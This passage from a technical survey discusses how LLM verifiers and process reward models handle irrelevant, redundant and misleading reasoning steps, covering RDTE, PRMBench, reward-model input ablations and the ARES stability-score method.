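Weir and colleagues trained the last two verifiers on GPT-4's ratings of about 24,000 further steps for each kind of question, a method called distillation. The small RoBERTa classifier scored higher than GPT-4. On the science steps, its precision was 68%, compared with 55% for GPT-4 with rules and examples, but its recall was 57%, compared with 90%.

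GPT-4's ranking depends on whose labels count as correct. BaRDa's prompt asks whether the conclusion reasonably follows, and one of its examples accepts a step in which either premise would be enough alone. With that prompt, GPT-4 did better on BaRDa and worse on RDTE than it did with the RDTE prompts. Part of the gap on BaRDa arose because Weir and colleagues counted only a score of 5 from GPT-4 as a pass. With a cutoff of 4, the RDTE prompts scored 80 and 81 on BaRDa, close to the 83 for BaRDa's own prompt.

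The RoBERTa filter is a clearer case, since Weir and colleagues tested the same network before and after training on GPT-4's ratings. Training raised its score on the science steps from 37 to 66 and left its BaRDa score at 72. But its precision on BaRDa rose from 68% to 83% while its recall fell from 95% to 47%, so after training it rejected more than half of the steps labeled good. The published figures don't show how many of these steps it rejected because of an unneeded premise.

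### Better trees and a partly circular score

Weir and colleagues then used the distilled verifiers in TREEWISE, a system that answers a question by building an entailment tree for each option. Accuracy rose from 72.8% to 79.2% on EntailmentBank questions with a clean set of facts as the source, from 69.0% to 73.2% on the same questions with Wikipedia as the source, and from 46.1% to 51.3% on HotpotQA. The test sets have only 340 and 419 questions, so each gain is of borderline size, but accuracy rose in all three comparisons.

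Tree quality also rose, by about 3 to 4 points out of 100. This is weaker evidence, because GPT-4 both judged the trees and produced the training data under the RDTE rules. A verifier trained to imitate GPT-4 would likely pick trees that GPT-4 scores highly.

None of these results shows that a verifier detected an irrelevant premise. Weir and colleagues compared only the pass-or-fail verdicts with human labels, and didn't evaluate the models' ratings for relevance and redundancy. The distilled RoBERTa doesn't output such ratings. A step with an irrelevant premise often has another flaw, so a verifier can reject the step for that flaw instead. In one of the prompt's examples, the premises "armor cannot be punctured" and "iron conducts electricity" are meant to prove that a suit of armour conducts electricity. The first premise is irrelevant, but a verifier could fail the step only because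 no premise establishes that the armour is made of iron.

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) has the same gap. One of its prompts instructs the model to consider acceptability, relevance and sufficiency before choosing the more logical of two arguments, but the model outputs only the choice. The best model's agreement with people was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect), and the paper reports no separate result for relevance.

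### Relevance as a separate label

REVEAL, the dataset that Jacovi and colleagues built from model-written answers, uses the opposite convention. Annotators mark whether a step is relevant to the question, but an irrelevant step doesn't make the chain of reasoning incorrect. REVEAL also rates a whole step against the question, while RDTE rates a premise against the conclusion of one step.

REVEAL is a poor test of whether verifiers recognise irrelevance. Only about 47 of its 3,360 steps are irrelevant, and every verifier that Jacovi and colleagues tried defaulted to labelling every step relevant. Human annotators also found some cases hard. Among 52 logical steps that Jacovi and colleagues set aside because the annotators disagreed, 23% involved a dispute about relevance.

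*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) describes a verifier that checks only relevance. In the paper's main example, tickets cost $40, Mr. Doe buys 10, and Mr. Benson buys 12 with a 5% discount on each ticket beyond the tenth. The problem is to find how much Mr. Benson paid, which is $476. If a solution starts by calculating that Mr. Doe paid $400, that step is correct but irrelevant to the question.

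The experiments used Falcon-40B, an open language model from 2023, as both solver and verifier. The relevance prompt contains the problem, the previous steps, the new step and a question about whether the new step adds information that helps solve the problem. The model answers several times, and the share of "relevant" answers is the step's relevance score. Two other verifiers check the arithmetic and look for contradictions, and a fourth score measures how predictable the text is to the model.

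For each verifier, the score of a whole solution is the geometric mean of its step scores. Suppose the Mr. Doe step gets 0.2 for relevance and five other steps get 1. The solution's relevance score is then

(0.2 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1)^(1/6) ≈ 0.76.

The final score is a weighted average in which predictability counts twice and the other three count once, so the idle step lowers it by only about 0.05. This scheme penalizes irrelevance lightly unless a step scores exactly 0, which would reduce the whole solution's relevance score to 0.

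The system sampled 40 solutions per problem and chose the one with the highest score. Adding the relevance verifier to the other verifiers raised accuracy on five of nine datasets and lowered it on four. Accuracy rose most on questions about dates, from 64.7% to 69.1%, and fell most on a task about the last letters of words, from 46.0% to 41.6%. On GSM8K, it fell from 48.0% to 45.9%.

A relevance check can give a low score to a step the solver needs. In the Coinflip problems, some people flip a coin and others don't, and the solver must say whether it is still heads up. Steps recording that someone had not flipped the coin got lower relevance scores on average, although the solver needs that information to keep track of the coin.

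The relevance scores had only a small positive correlation with human ratings, and the eight annotators often disagreed with one another. A weak signal can still help choose among many solutions. In a simulation with artificial scores, a verifier whose scores correlated at 0.1 with human judgment raised the success rate from 0.19 to 0.23.

### Direct tests from 2025 and 2026

*What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang et al., 2025) compares language models' relevance judgments with expert labels, a comparison missing from the RDTE experiments. Specialists in mathematics education labelled every step of 200 model-written solutions for relevance. A step is relevant if it is grounded in the question and addresses a necessary part of the solution.

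GPT-4o matched the relevance labels for 91.5% of steps from GSM8K problems and 87.3% of steps from the harder MATH problems. Most steps are relevant, so macro-F1, which gives the relevant and irrelevant classes equal weight, is more informative than raw agreement. GPT-4o's macro-F1 for relevance was 0.74 on GSM8K and 0.71 on MATH, compared with 0.79 and 0.82 for correctness. A judge that called every step relevant would score just under 0.5 for relevance. So GPT-4o could recognise some irrelevant steps, though less reliably than it recognised wrong ones.

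Do and colleagues obtained these judgments by hiding all later steps from the verifier, so that hindsight wouldn't influence its verdict. This helped considerably with judging correctness. For relevance, the gain was small for GPT-4o, and two of the seven models did slightly worse on MATH. That isn't surprising, since whether a fact is needed can depend on what the solver does with it later.

"Relevance" also has looser meanings. The judge's instructions in *MME-CoT* (2025), a benchmark for models that work with images and text, count a step as relevant if it is an attempt to reach a solution, even if it is wrong. They also count a repeat of an earlier relevant step as relevant, while RDTE gives its lowest redundancy rating to a premise that repeats another. Relevance scores from different datasets therefore can't be compared directly.

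Relevance to a reader also differs from importance to the solver. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured a step's importance by having a model continue its solution many times from just before and just after the step. In one geometry solution, the model checks itself in two similar-looking steps. One left the chance of reaching the model's final answer unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the solutions identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but not nearly as well as the measurement noise would allow.

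### When a falling score is an error

The case for marking a step down is strongest in a search like TREEWISE's. An unneeded premise takes effort to prove, and if it is false or hard to prove, the search may abandon a conclusion that the other premises fully support. Unneeded premises are also a problem in steps written for people, because readers will assume that every premise is there for a reason. But rejecting the whole step goes further than necessary, since the system could delete the premise about gravitational force and keep the two about the Earth and the Moon.

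The case for a separate label is that a combined score hides what went wrong. A 3 in RDTE can mean a sound step with an unneeded premise, or relevant premises that leave out part of the argument. Researchers can combine separate validity and relevance scores later, but they can't recover them from a single number. (RDTE does include separate relevance ratings, but its sufficiency scores already have the caps applied.) People and models are also less reliable at judging relevance, so including it may add noise to a judgment about validity. And steps that look unnecessary sometimes help. *Valid ≠ Necessary* deleted steps that seemed to make little progress, had a model finish the solutions, and found that accuracy fell by 5.4 points.

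I think the separate label is better for a verifier that scores whether the conclusion follows. RDTE's convention suits a filter that chooses which steps are worth pursuing.

Suppose a verifier scores the Earth and Moon step at 0.95, then at 0.40 once the premise about gravitational force is added. The shift of −0.55 is an error if the score is supposed to measure whether the conclusion follows. Under RDTE's rules, the drop is correct, and keeping the score at 0.95 would be an error.

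If RDTE's distilled RoBERTa lowered a step's score for an irrelevant or redundant premise, it would be following its training labels. Removing a *needed* premise avoids this problem, because the score should fall whether or not the labeling convention penalizes unneeded premises.

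## Process reward models and redundant or misleading steps

RDTE lowers a step's score for an unneeded premise. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), the main test for process reward models that covers unneeded material, instead penalises whole steps. It contains 6,216 maths solutions, most with deliberate faults, with 83,456 labelled steps in total. The solutions are fixed, so the benchmark tests only verifiers, including reward models and general-purpose language models prompted as judges.

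### Planting faults in correct solutions

Song and colleagues started from PRM800K, a large collection of model-written maths solutions in which people had labelled each step. They picked solutions with no wrong steps and had GPT-4o introduce one type of fault into each. GPT-4o could change steps, add steps or rewrite the question, and then had to list the faulty steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the results and judged over 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable.

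Eight classes contain faults, and a ninth contains alternative solutions that are entirely correct. Three of the classes resemble adding or removing a premise.

In one problem, a scoop of gelato cost 1,200 lire in Italy and $1.50 in the United States, and the task is to find how many dollars 1,000,000 lire would be worth. The original solution calculates 1.50 ÷ 1,200 = 0.00125 and multiplies by 1,000,000 to get $1,250. GPT-4o added a step that repeats the division and another that repeats the multiplication. Both added steps are true but count as faulty because they are redundant.

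In an example of missing conditions, the original problem is |x − 3| = 5, with the solutions 8 and −2. GPT-4o changed the equation to (√(x − 3))² = 5, added a step that treats it as the old equation, and kept the remaining steps. The answer −2 is now wrong, because x − 3 can't be negative under the square root. This change is more like removing a needed premise than adding an unneeded one.

One example of a deceptive step involves the mean value theorem, which guarantees that a smooth function of one variable has a point in any interval where its slope equals its average slope over the interval. The problem asks for a proof of the same claim for a function with three components. This extended claim is false because each component may need a different point, and the original solution gives a counterexample. GPT-4o replaced the counterexample with a short "proof" whose third step asserts that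 the theorem extends to such functions. That step is a misleading premise for the steps after it.

An example from another class, which covers statements that contradict the known facts, is even closer to inserting a misleading premise. GPT-4o added a 10% transaction fee that isn't in the problem to the gelato solution, changing the answer to $1,375. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that two reward models reacted very differently to unsupported assumptions inserted into solutions.

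### An added step has its own score

The verifier scores an added step and also uses it as context for every later step, whereas a premise added to a step's input gets no score of its own. With the gelato solution, a tester can therefore measure both the score of the repeated division and how much the repetition shifts the scores of later steps.

Ideally, the scores of later steps should not change, as with any distractor. The right score for the repeated step depends on what the verifier is meant to measure. If it measures whether a step follows, the score should be high, because the division is correct. If it predicts whether the final answer will be right, the score should stay about where it was before the repetition. PRMBench requires a low score, or a high score on a separate redundancy scale.

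A misleading step makes the steps after it harder to judge. After the gelato solution introduces its 10% fee, the next step correctly adds 10% to $1,250. Balcan and colleagues' definition assumes that earlier steps are correct, so a verifier that follows it can accept this step, while one that counts inherited errors should reject it.

### Results by class

Song and colleagues treat each verdict as a choice between "ordinary" and "faulty" and combine two F1 scores:

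PRMScore = w₁ × (F1 for faulty steps) + w₂ × (F1 for ordinary steps).

The published scores match weights of ½ each. Because faulty steps are a minority, a verifier that accepted every step would still score between 44 and 47 out of 100 on the three classes described above.

| Verifier | Redundant steps | Missing conditions | Deceptive steps | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.2 | 81.6 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
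| Average of 14 open reward models | 50.5 | 54.4 | 59.5 | 57.7 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 61.0 | 55.7 | 58.0 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 49.0 | 57.6 | 69.1 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 50.4 | 60.3 | 71.2 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 62.5 | 65.7 | 66.8 |
| o1-mini | 65.6 | 61.8 | 64.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 68.5 | 60.3 | 65.7 | 68.8 |

The human scores come from three volunteers and 50 cases per class. o1-mini attempted only 394 cases in total. The last three rows are for prompted language models.

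The separate accuracies are more informative than the combined score. In the next table, "rejected" is the percentage of faulty steps that the verifier flagged, and "accepted" is the percentage of the other steps in the same solutions that it passed.

| Verifier | Redundant: rejected | Accepted | Missing condition: rejected | Accepted | Deceptive: rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
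| ReasonEval-7B | 25.1 | 94.0 | 15.4 | 95.4 | 16.9 | 96.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 3.5 | 98.0 | 18.1 | 95.6 | 37.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 5.4 | 97.4 | 24.1 | 93.8 | 44.3 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o | 70.4 | 66.5 | 34.7 | 88.8 | 39.3 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 47.1 | 90.9 | 28.0 | 90.5 | 37.0 | 91.8 |

The smaller Qwen model rejected 3.5% of redundant steps and 2.0% of other steps, so it barely distinguished them. Song and colleagues regard this as a weakness of current reward models, although a model that scores correctness should accept a repeated calculation, since it is still correct. They suggest that reward models might become stricter about redundancy if they were trained on fewer steps with PRM800K's "neutral" label, which often marks redundant steps. The models would then no longer be scoring correctness alone.

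The results on missing conditions are more concerning, because those steps are wrong under either standard. No verifier in the table rejected more than 35% of them. The Qwen models rejected deceptive steps more often, but even the larger model accepted more than half.

The table also allows a rough estimate of whether redundant steps affect the verdicts on neighbouring steps. In the redundancy class, the average solution has 15.3 steps, of which 2.0 are redundant, and the first redundant step is about the eighth. Roughly half of the other steps therefore come after an insertion. The smaller Qwen model rejected only 2% of the other steps, so even if the insertions caused all of those rejections, they affected only about 4% of the steps that followed. This is fairly good evidence that redundant steps seldom make this model reject valid steps. However, the estimate can't detect smaller changes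 in the score, and a model that accepts most deceptive steps is unlikely to reject valid ones anyway. PRMBench has the original and altered versions of each solution, so a researcher could measure the score shift directly by comparing scores on the steps the two versions share.

GPT-4o had the opposite problem, catching most redundant steps but also flagging a third of the ordinary ones in the same solutions. The prompted models scored each step separately for validity and redundancy, and GPT-4o presumably rated many ordinary steps as redundant. Such ratings would have some basis, because the original solutions contain chatty remarks such as "That's true".

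### True statements labelled as faulty

PRMBench labels such remarks inconsistently. Its prompt for creating redundant steps uses the gelato solution as a worked example and lists "That's the final answer", which was already in the original, as a faulty step. The list omits the last line, which restates the answer. Yet the prompt for the judges gives the maximum redundancy score to the same last line in a similar gelato solution. People still scored 80.2 on this class, so most of the labels must be recognisable.

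The line between false and irrelevant steps is also blurred. In another printed case, the problem is a product of cosines that simplifies to sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8). GPT-4o added a detour through the formula for the sum of two sines, which doesn't help with a product. The labels mark eight consecutive steps as faulty, although the formula is correct, and so are its application to the two angles, the simplification after that, and a later remark that the detour doesn't help. The detour's only miscalculation comes between the simplification and that remark.

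Gemini 2.0 Thinking accepted five of these eight steps, and its accuracy on the solution was 62.5%. Three of the five are true. A verifier that judges whether statements are correct therefore loses marks here, even though the case is meant to test for false statements, not redundancy.

It is also unclear how well the benchmark's score predicts a reward model's success at choosing solutions. Song and colleagues had reward models pick the best of eight solutions to each problem, and compared each model's success with its PRMScore. The rank correlation (Somers' D, which runs from −1 to 1) was −0.05 for seven models on two sets of problems, and 0.28 for thirteen models on four sets. However, the models' success differed by only a point or two, so a strong correlation would have been hard to detect.

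### Reward models from 2026

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest later scores. Its 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.5 on redundant steps, 65.9 on missing conditions, 75.2 on deceptive steps and 74.6 overall. The model scored far above older open reward models, but only one point above Gemini 2.0 Thinking on redundancy and still about ten points below people.

Unlike most process reward models, GPRM takes as input the steps after the one it is scoring, along with its own verdicts on the earlier ones, and checks whether the rest of the solution uses the current step. This should help with redundancy, because nothing after the repeated division depends on it. It can also prevent false alarms. Without the later steps, the model put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases, and with them in 15.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement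 to exploratory detours that turn out to be useful. However, to score a step during a search, the system first has to complete the solution.

Some of GPRM's advantage on PRMBench may come from its training. Zhang and colleagues inserted specific types of error into correct solutions, much as Song and colleagues did, and later trained the model on hard examples from PRM800K. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison because the benchmark's solutions come from that dataset.

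Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, tried to reduce the acceptance of faulty steps. They blame the training data: 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. Their method gives the model a good step and a bad step with the same problem and the same earlier steps, and trains it to score the good one higher. The loss for a pair is

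L = −log σ(r_good − r_bad),

where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the gap between the scores grows. Across PRMBench, the share of faulty steps that the model accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%.

Many of the bad steps are later steps from the same solution, moved forward. For example, the root of a quadratic equation might appear before the simplifications that lead to it. Training on these pairs should make the score depend on whether the solution has already established what a step needs, much as a removal test requires. But some of the pairs probably train the model incorrectly, because a step can still be valid after it is moved. In Alice's apple problem from the Natural Program experiment, the line giving the money from the sale depends only on a fact in the question, so it stays valid when moved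 forward, but the method would still use it as a bad step.

### Removing the question

A process reward model's input also includes the question, which is where GSM-IC and similar datasets put their distractors. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, investigated how much reward models use it. They took solutions to maths problems and changed the input in six ways:

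- removing the question
- removing the first half of the steps
- removing the last half of the steps
- removing all the steps and leaving only the final answer
- swapping in the question from a different problem
- replacing the numbers in the question with random ones.

The effect of each change to the input was measured as |r − r*|, where r is the score with the full input and r* is the score with the changed input. For process reward models, the score of a solution was the score of its last step. With a small reward model from the Skywork family and 32 solutions per question, removing the question changed the scores least, and removing all the steps changed them much more. A wrong question had a larger effect than no question, and random numbers had the largest effect of the three changes to the question, especially on GSM8K.

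Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is coherent more than whether it solves the problem. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a model that checked solutions carefully against the question could produce the same pattern. Solutions often repeat the facts they use, as the gelato solution does when its first step lists all three numbers, so removing the question may remove little information. Putting random numbers in the question, however, makes it contradict the solution. Still, a strict verifier should also penalize numbers that have no source when the question is missing.

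The comparison with removed steps isn't quite fair either. When the last half of a solution is missing, r* is the score of an unfinished solution, so if the model forecasts the final answer, its forecast can reasonably change. Absolute differences also hide the direction of the change. Random numbers in the question should lower the score of a correct solution, but an incorrect solution should keep its low score.

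Xu and colleagues also tested a wider range of reward models on choosing among several solutions, using the altered inputs. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, across four sets of problems. The Skywork model chose among 16 solutions and the Llama models among 8. One Llama model is an outcome reward model, which scores a solution only by its result.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B | Llama process model | Llama outcome model |
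|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model, single solution | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Full input | 66.5 | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| Last half of steps removed | 64.6 | 29.7 | 32.6 |
| Wrong question | 65.4 | 23.2 | 24.0 |

Removing the question reduced the Skywork model's gain from choosing among solutions by only 0.4 points, but that gain was only 2.1 points. The Llama models lost 1.9 and 3.0 points, or roughly a quarter of their gains, and 4.5 and 6.1 points on GSM8K alone. The outcome model lost as much without the question as without the first half of the steps. With the wrong question, the Llama models did slightly worse than using no reward model. Their scores therefore depend on the question, though much of their gain remains without it.

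These results matter for any test that adds distractors to the question. Suppose a researcher adds the sentence about the neighbour's bus ride to Jeanne's ticket problem and gives a reward model the same correct solution as before. A model that hardly uses the question will give almost the same score and look robust, like the verifier that ignored its premises in the mirror example. Here too, the test needs a second change that should lower the score. For example, if Jeanne has 3 tickets instead of 5, she needs 10 more, so the old answer of 8 is wrong.

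Relying on a solution's coherence could help a verifier handle idle distractors but make misused ones harder to catch. The solution that counts the sister's lollipops as Jean's starts with 30 + 18 = 48 and is consistent from there on. The verifier can find the error only by checking the solution against the question, where the 18 lollipops are the sister's.

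## Leaving doubtful earlier claims out of the premises

When a verifier has full context, any wrong step becomes a misleading premise for later steps, even though no one deliberately inserted it. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Weiqiu You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator x, so x is 14. The solver miscopies 2/5 as 3/5, makes an arithmetic slip to get 5x = 9x − 20, and concludes that x = 5. That conclusion follows from the incorrect equation, so a verifier that reads the whole solution may accept it.

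The ARES method (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability) leaves doubtful claims out of the premises. PARC also catches inherited errors, but unlike ARES, it first has to work out which steps depend on which.

### How ARES scores a chain

ARES works on a chain of n given claims, C₁ to Cₙ, followed by m steps, Cₙ₊₁ to Cₙ₊ₘ. The given claims are the facts and rules in the problem. ARES also needs an ordinary verifier, E(P, c), which returns a number between 0 and 1 for how well the premises P support the claim c. One pass goes like this:

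1. Include each given claim Cᵢ with probability pᵢ, which the user chooses.
2. Score the next step against the included claims only.
3. Add that step to the premises with probability equal to its score.
4. Repeat 2 and 3 until the end of the chain.

ARES makes N passes and averages each step's scores. A step that always scores 0.9 serves as a premise in about nine passes out of ten, and a step that always scores 0 never does.

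The average estimates the *stability score* of step k:

τₖ = Σ E(C(α), Cₙ₊ₖ) × Pr[α].

Here α is a list of ones and zeros that shows which earlier claims are included, and C(α) is the set of included claims. The sum runs over all 2ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ such lists. For the tenth step after ten given claims, there are 524,288 lists, so ARES samples them.

For the given claims, the probability of a list is

Pr[α₁, …, αₙ] = Π pᵢ^αᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − αᵢ).

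The paper prints the last exponent as αᵢ, which must be a misprint. With pᵢ = 0.95, that exponent would give a weight of 0.0475 to including a claim and 1 to leaving it out. The paper's explainer on DebugML has the correct exponent. For each step, the probability is then multiplied by the step's score if the step is included, or by 1 minus the score if it is left out. Both versions of the formula omit the second factor, but the sampling procedure handles it correctly.

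### A false second step

Alice's apples, from the Natural Program experiment, make a small example if the solver gets one sum wrong. The given claims are that Alice gets 5 apples, that they cost $2 each with 50% off, and that she sells 2 of them for $1. The solver writes:

1. The price per apple is 2 × 0.5 = $1.
2. The apples cost 5 × 1 = $6.
3. Alice is out 6 − 1 = $5.

Step 2 should be $5. Step 3 follows if the apples cost $6, but the given claims alone imply that she is out $4.

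Suppose every given claim is always in, and the verifier gives step 1 a score of 0.9 and step 2 a score of 0.1. Step 3 gets 0.90 when step 2 is among the premises and 0.05 when it isn't. (These scores are invented, and for simplicity step 1 makes no difference to the other two.) There are four combinations:

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Probability | Score of step 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | in | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.0810 |
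| in | out | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.0405 |
| out | in | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.0090 |
| out | out | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |

The products add up to τ₃ = 0.135, so ARES would flag step 3 at any ordinary threshold. The same verifier would score the step 0.90 if its input included all the earlier claims.

Checking step 3 against the given claims alone would also work here, with a score of 0.05. In principle it always works for deductive steps, because whatever follows from a valid intermediate step also follows from the claims it was derived from. But the verifier has to redo the whole derivation in one judgment, which gets harder as the chain gets longer.

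### The number of passes

You and colleagues prove that the estimates for all m steps are within ε of the exact scores, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. For an average of N independent numbers between 0 and 1, the chance of differing from the expected value by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). The chance that at least one of m averages is off by that much is at most m times that bound. Setting 2m·exp(−2Nε²) equal to δ and solving for N gives the result.

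For ten steps with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, ARES needs 265 passes, since ln(200)/0.02 ≈ 264.9. This number grows slowly with chain length, reaching 346 for 50 steps. The explainer's version of the bound leaves out m, the number of steps, because it covers only a single step, for which 150 passes are enough.

ARES makes fewer calls to the verifier than it makes passes, because many passes arrive at the same premises and it reuses the score. In the experiments it needed between 3% and 31% of the samples in the bound, which is still far more than one call per step. Loosening ε to 0.4 cuts the passes for ten steps to 17. You and colleagues see no significant loss from this, but the score on PRMBench fell from 64.0% to 59.5%, which eliminates ARES's advantage there over checking against all earlier claims.

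### Chains with a missing rule

Most test sets have few inherited errors or don't label them consistently, so You and colleagues built two of their own. In ClaimTrees, the given claims are a starting symbol and a shuffled list of rules, such as "AZ → DG", which means that DG can be derived from AZ. A correct chain applies one rule after another. To create an error, the researchers delete one rule from the given claims but keep the step that uses it in the chain. That step and every later step count as unsound.

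CaptainCookRecipes applies the same idea to cooking. The rules state which actions must come before others, and the researchers remove an ingredient. In a printed omelette recipe with no cilantro, chopping the cilantro is unsound, as are beating the contents of the bowl and every later step that depends on it.

The ordinary ClaimTrees chains have no planted distractors, and in the printed examples the chain uses every rule. Each step still has many unneeded premises, since it depends only on one rule and the symbol it starts from. In a 50-step chain, nearly 50 other rules are irrelevant to the step being checked.

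### Results on four test sets

The other two test sets are PRMBench, with its planted faults, and DeltaBench, which has long model-written solutions. The main experiments included each given claim with probability 0.95. The language models acting as E chose among seven labels, ranging from "Very Likely" (1.0) to "Very Unlikely" (0.0). For every method, the researchers used labelled examples to choose the threshold below which a step counts as an error. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent.

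| Test set and verifier | ARES | All earlier claims | Given claims only | Whole chain judged at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench, GPT-4o-mini | 64.0 | 59.6 | 48.4 | 64.3 |
| DeltaBench, GPT-4o-mini | 70.8 | 69.9 | 59.4 | 38.1 |
| ClaimTrees, GPT-4o-mini | 90.3 | 49.1 | 61.9 | 62.8 |
| CaptainCookRecipes, GPT-4o-mini | 63.3 | 42.8 | 58.9 | 53.0 |
| PRMBench, Qwen3-4B | 63.6 | 64.1 | 53.0 | 67.5 |
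| DeltaBench, Qwen3-4B | 49.8 | 50.6 | 57.9 | 49.4 |
| ClaimTrees, Qwen3-4B | 72.3 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 50.2 |
| CaptainCookRecipes, Qwen3-4B | 51.7 | 38.4 | 36.7 | 36.6 |

The paper's headline figure of 72.1% is the average of ARES's four scores with GPT-4o-mini. The reported 8.2-point improvement roughly matches a comparison with the best other method on each test set. About 85% of it comes from ClaimTrees, and the average gain on the other three sets is less than 2 points.

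With Qwen3-4B, ARES did slightly worse than checking against all earlier claims on PRMBench (63.6% compared with 64.1%) and on DeltaBench. You et al. found that this small model often accepted the next claim whatever the premises were. If a verifier accepts wrong steps, ARES keeps them as premises.

Process reward models can also serve as E. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as E, ARES and the check against all earlier claims both scored 73.6% on PRMBench, while the same reward model used in the ordinary way scored 74.9%. On ten-step ClaimTrees chains, ARES scored 73.3%, the check against all earlier claims scored 71.5%, and the reward model used in the ordinary way scored 59.4%. Most of the gain on ClaimTrees therefore came from using the reward model to check one claim at a time.

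In another experiment, each method had to pick the original PRMBench solution over the altered one. When the choice depended on the average step score, ARES was right 73% of the time, compared with 79% for checking against all earlier claims. When it depended on the last step alone, ARES was right 66% of the time and checking against all earlier claims 24%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the 24% probably reflects ties that counted as failures.

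### Long chains and the meaning of "unsound"

ARES's largest advantage is on long chains. These are the macro-F1 scores on ClaimTrees with GPT-4o-mini, with every given claim always included in ARES:

| Steps in the chain | ARES | All earlier claims | Whole chain judged at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.3 | 67.3 | 80.3 |
| 10 | 93.6 | 53.8 | 75.0 |
| 20 | 97.8 | 44.0 | 58.6 |
| 30 | 97.1 | 38.7 | 48.2 |
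| 50 | 89.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |

Checking against the given claims alone also got worse, from 82.4% at five steps to 49.9% at thirty.

The gap between ARES and the check against all earlier claims is partly a difference in standards. In one printed chain, step 7 uses a rule from AZ to SG that doesn't exist, and step 8 uses a real rule to get from SG to C6. When GPT-4o-mini checks each step against all earlier claims, it gives step 7 a score of 0 and step 8 a score of 1. Both scores are right under Balcan and colleagues' definition, which assumes that the earlier steps are correct, but ClaimTrees labels step 8 as unsound, so the score of 1 counts as a mistake.

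A simple rule that marks every step after the first rejected one as unsound would close much of this gap in chains where each step depends on the one before it. You et al. don't report this comparison. ARES should do better than this rule when a chain branches, because leaving out a wrong claim lowers the scores of the steps that need it and has little effect on the others.

Another of their tests comes closer to measuring distraction. They inserted one, two or five steps that use non-existent rules into chains with five valid steps, and no later step relied on the inserted ones. The check against all earlier claims, including these false ones, still scored between 98% and 99%, while ARES scored between 96% and 100%. In these short chains, false premises that no later step depended on did almost no harm.

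### Irrelevant given claims stay in

ARES filters claims by whether earlier claims support them, not by whether they are relevant. If someone adds the fact that a mirror can hang on a wall to the given claims of the mirror step, that fact will be among the premises in 95% of the passes, or in all of them if p = 1. A true but useless step also stays in, because the verifier gives it a high score. A false given claim stays in too, unless the user assigns it a low probability. ARES can therefore remove misleading premises that the solver produced, but not ones that a tester planted in the problem.

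You et al. chose p = 0.95 partly to guard against "information overload". But this setting drops needed claims as often as unneeded ones, and a step that needs three given claims has all of them in only 86% of passes. On ClaimTrees, p = 1 gave better results at every length when E used the seven-label scale.

They did test irrelevant claims, using trees in which several starting points lead to the same end. The chain follows one branch, so the rules on the other branches are distractors. The table gives macro-F1 with GPT-4o-mini, with p = 0.95 for ARES:

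| Starting points | Depth | ARES | All earlier claims | Whole chain judged at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 92.7 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 87.5 | 79.9 | 77.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 88.7 | 76.1 | 79.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 92.0 | 78.3 | 88.1 |

The figures don't support the conclusion of You et al. that ARES can filter out irrelevant claims. Going from three starting points to five lowered all three scores in the shallow trees and raised all three in the deeper ones. The standard deviations are as high as 22 points, and the test included no version of the same chain without the extra branches. ARES scored highest in every row, but more likely because it handles inherited errors better.

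### A guarantee about the estimate

The bound on N guarantees only that the estimate is close to τₖ. Whether τₖ is high for correct steps and low for wrong ones depends entirely on E. If the verifier had given Alice's false second step 0.7 instead of 0.1, τ₃ would be 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645. This value is misleading, and running more passes would only bring ARES's estimate closer to it.

A "neutral" label becomes a score of 0.5, so a claim with that label joins the premises in half the passes. But for an inference classifier, neutral means that the claim doesn't follow, so by that standard it shouldn't become a premise at all.

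Stability scores can also fall along a valid chain. Suppose each step needs the one before it, and E gives a step 0.95 when the previous step is among its premises and 0 when it is missing. Then τₖ = 0.95ᵏ, which is 0.60 at the tenth step and 0.08 at the fiftieth. The weakest-step rule in NLProofS would give the chain 0.95 at either length. A threshold tuned on chains of one length may therefore be wrong for chains of another length.

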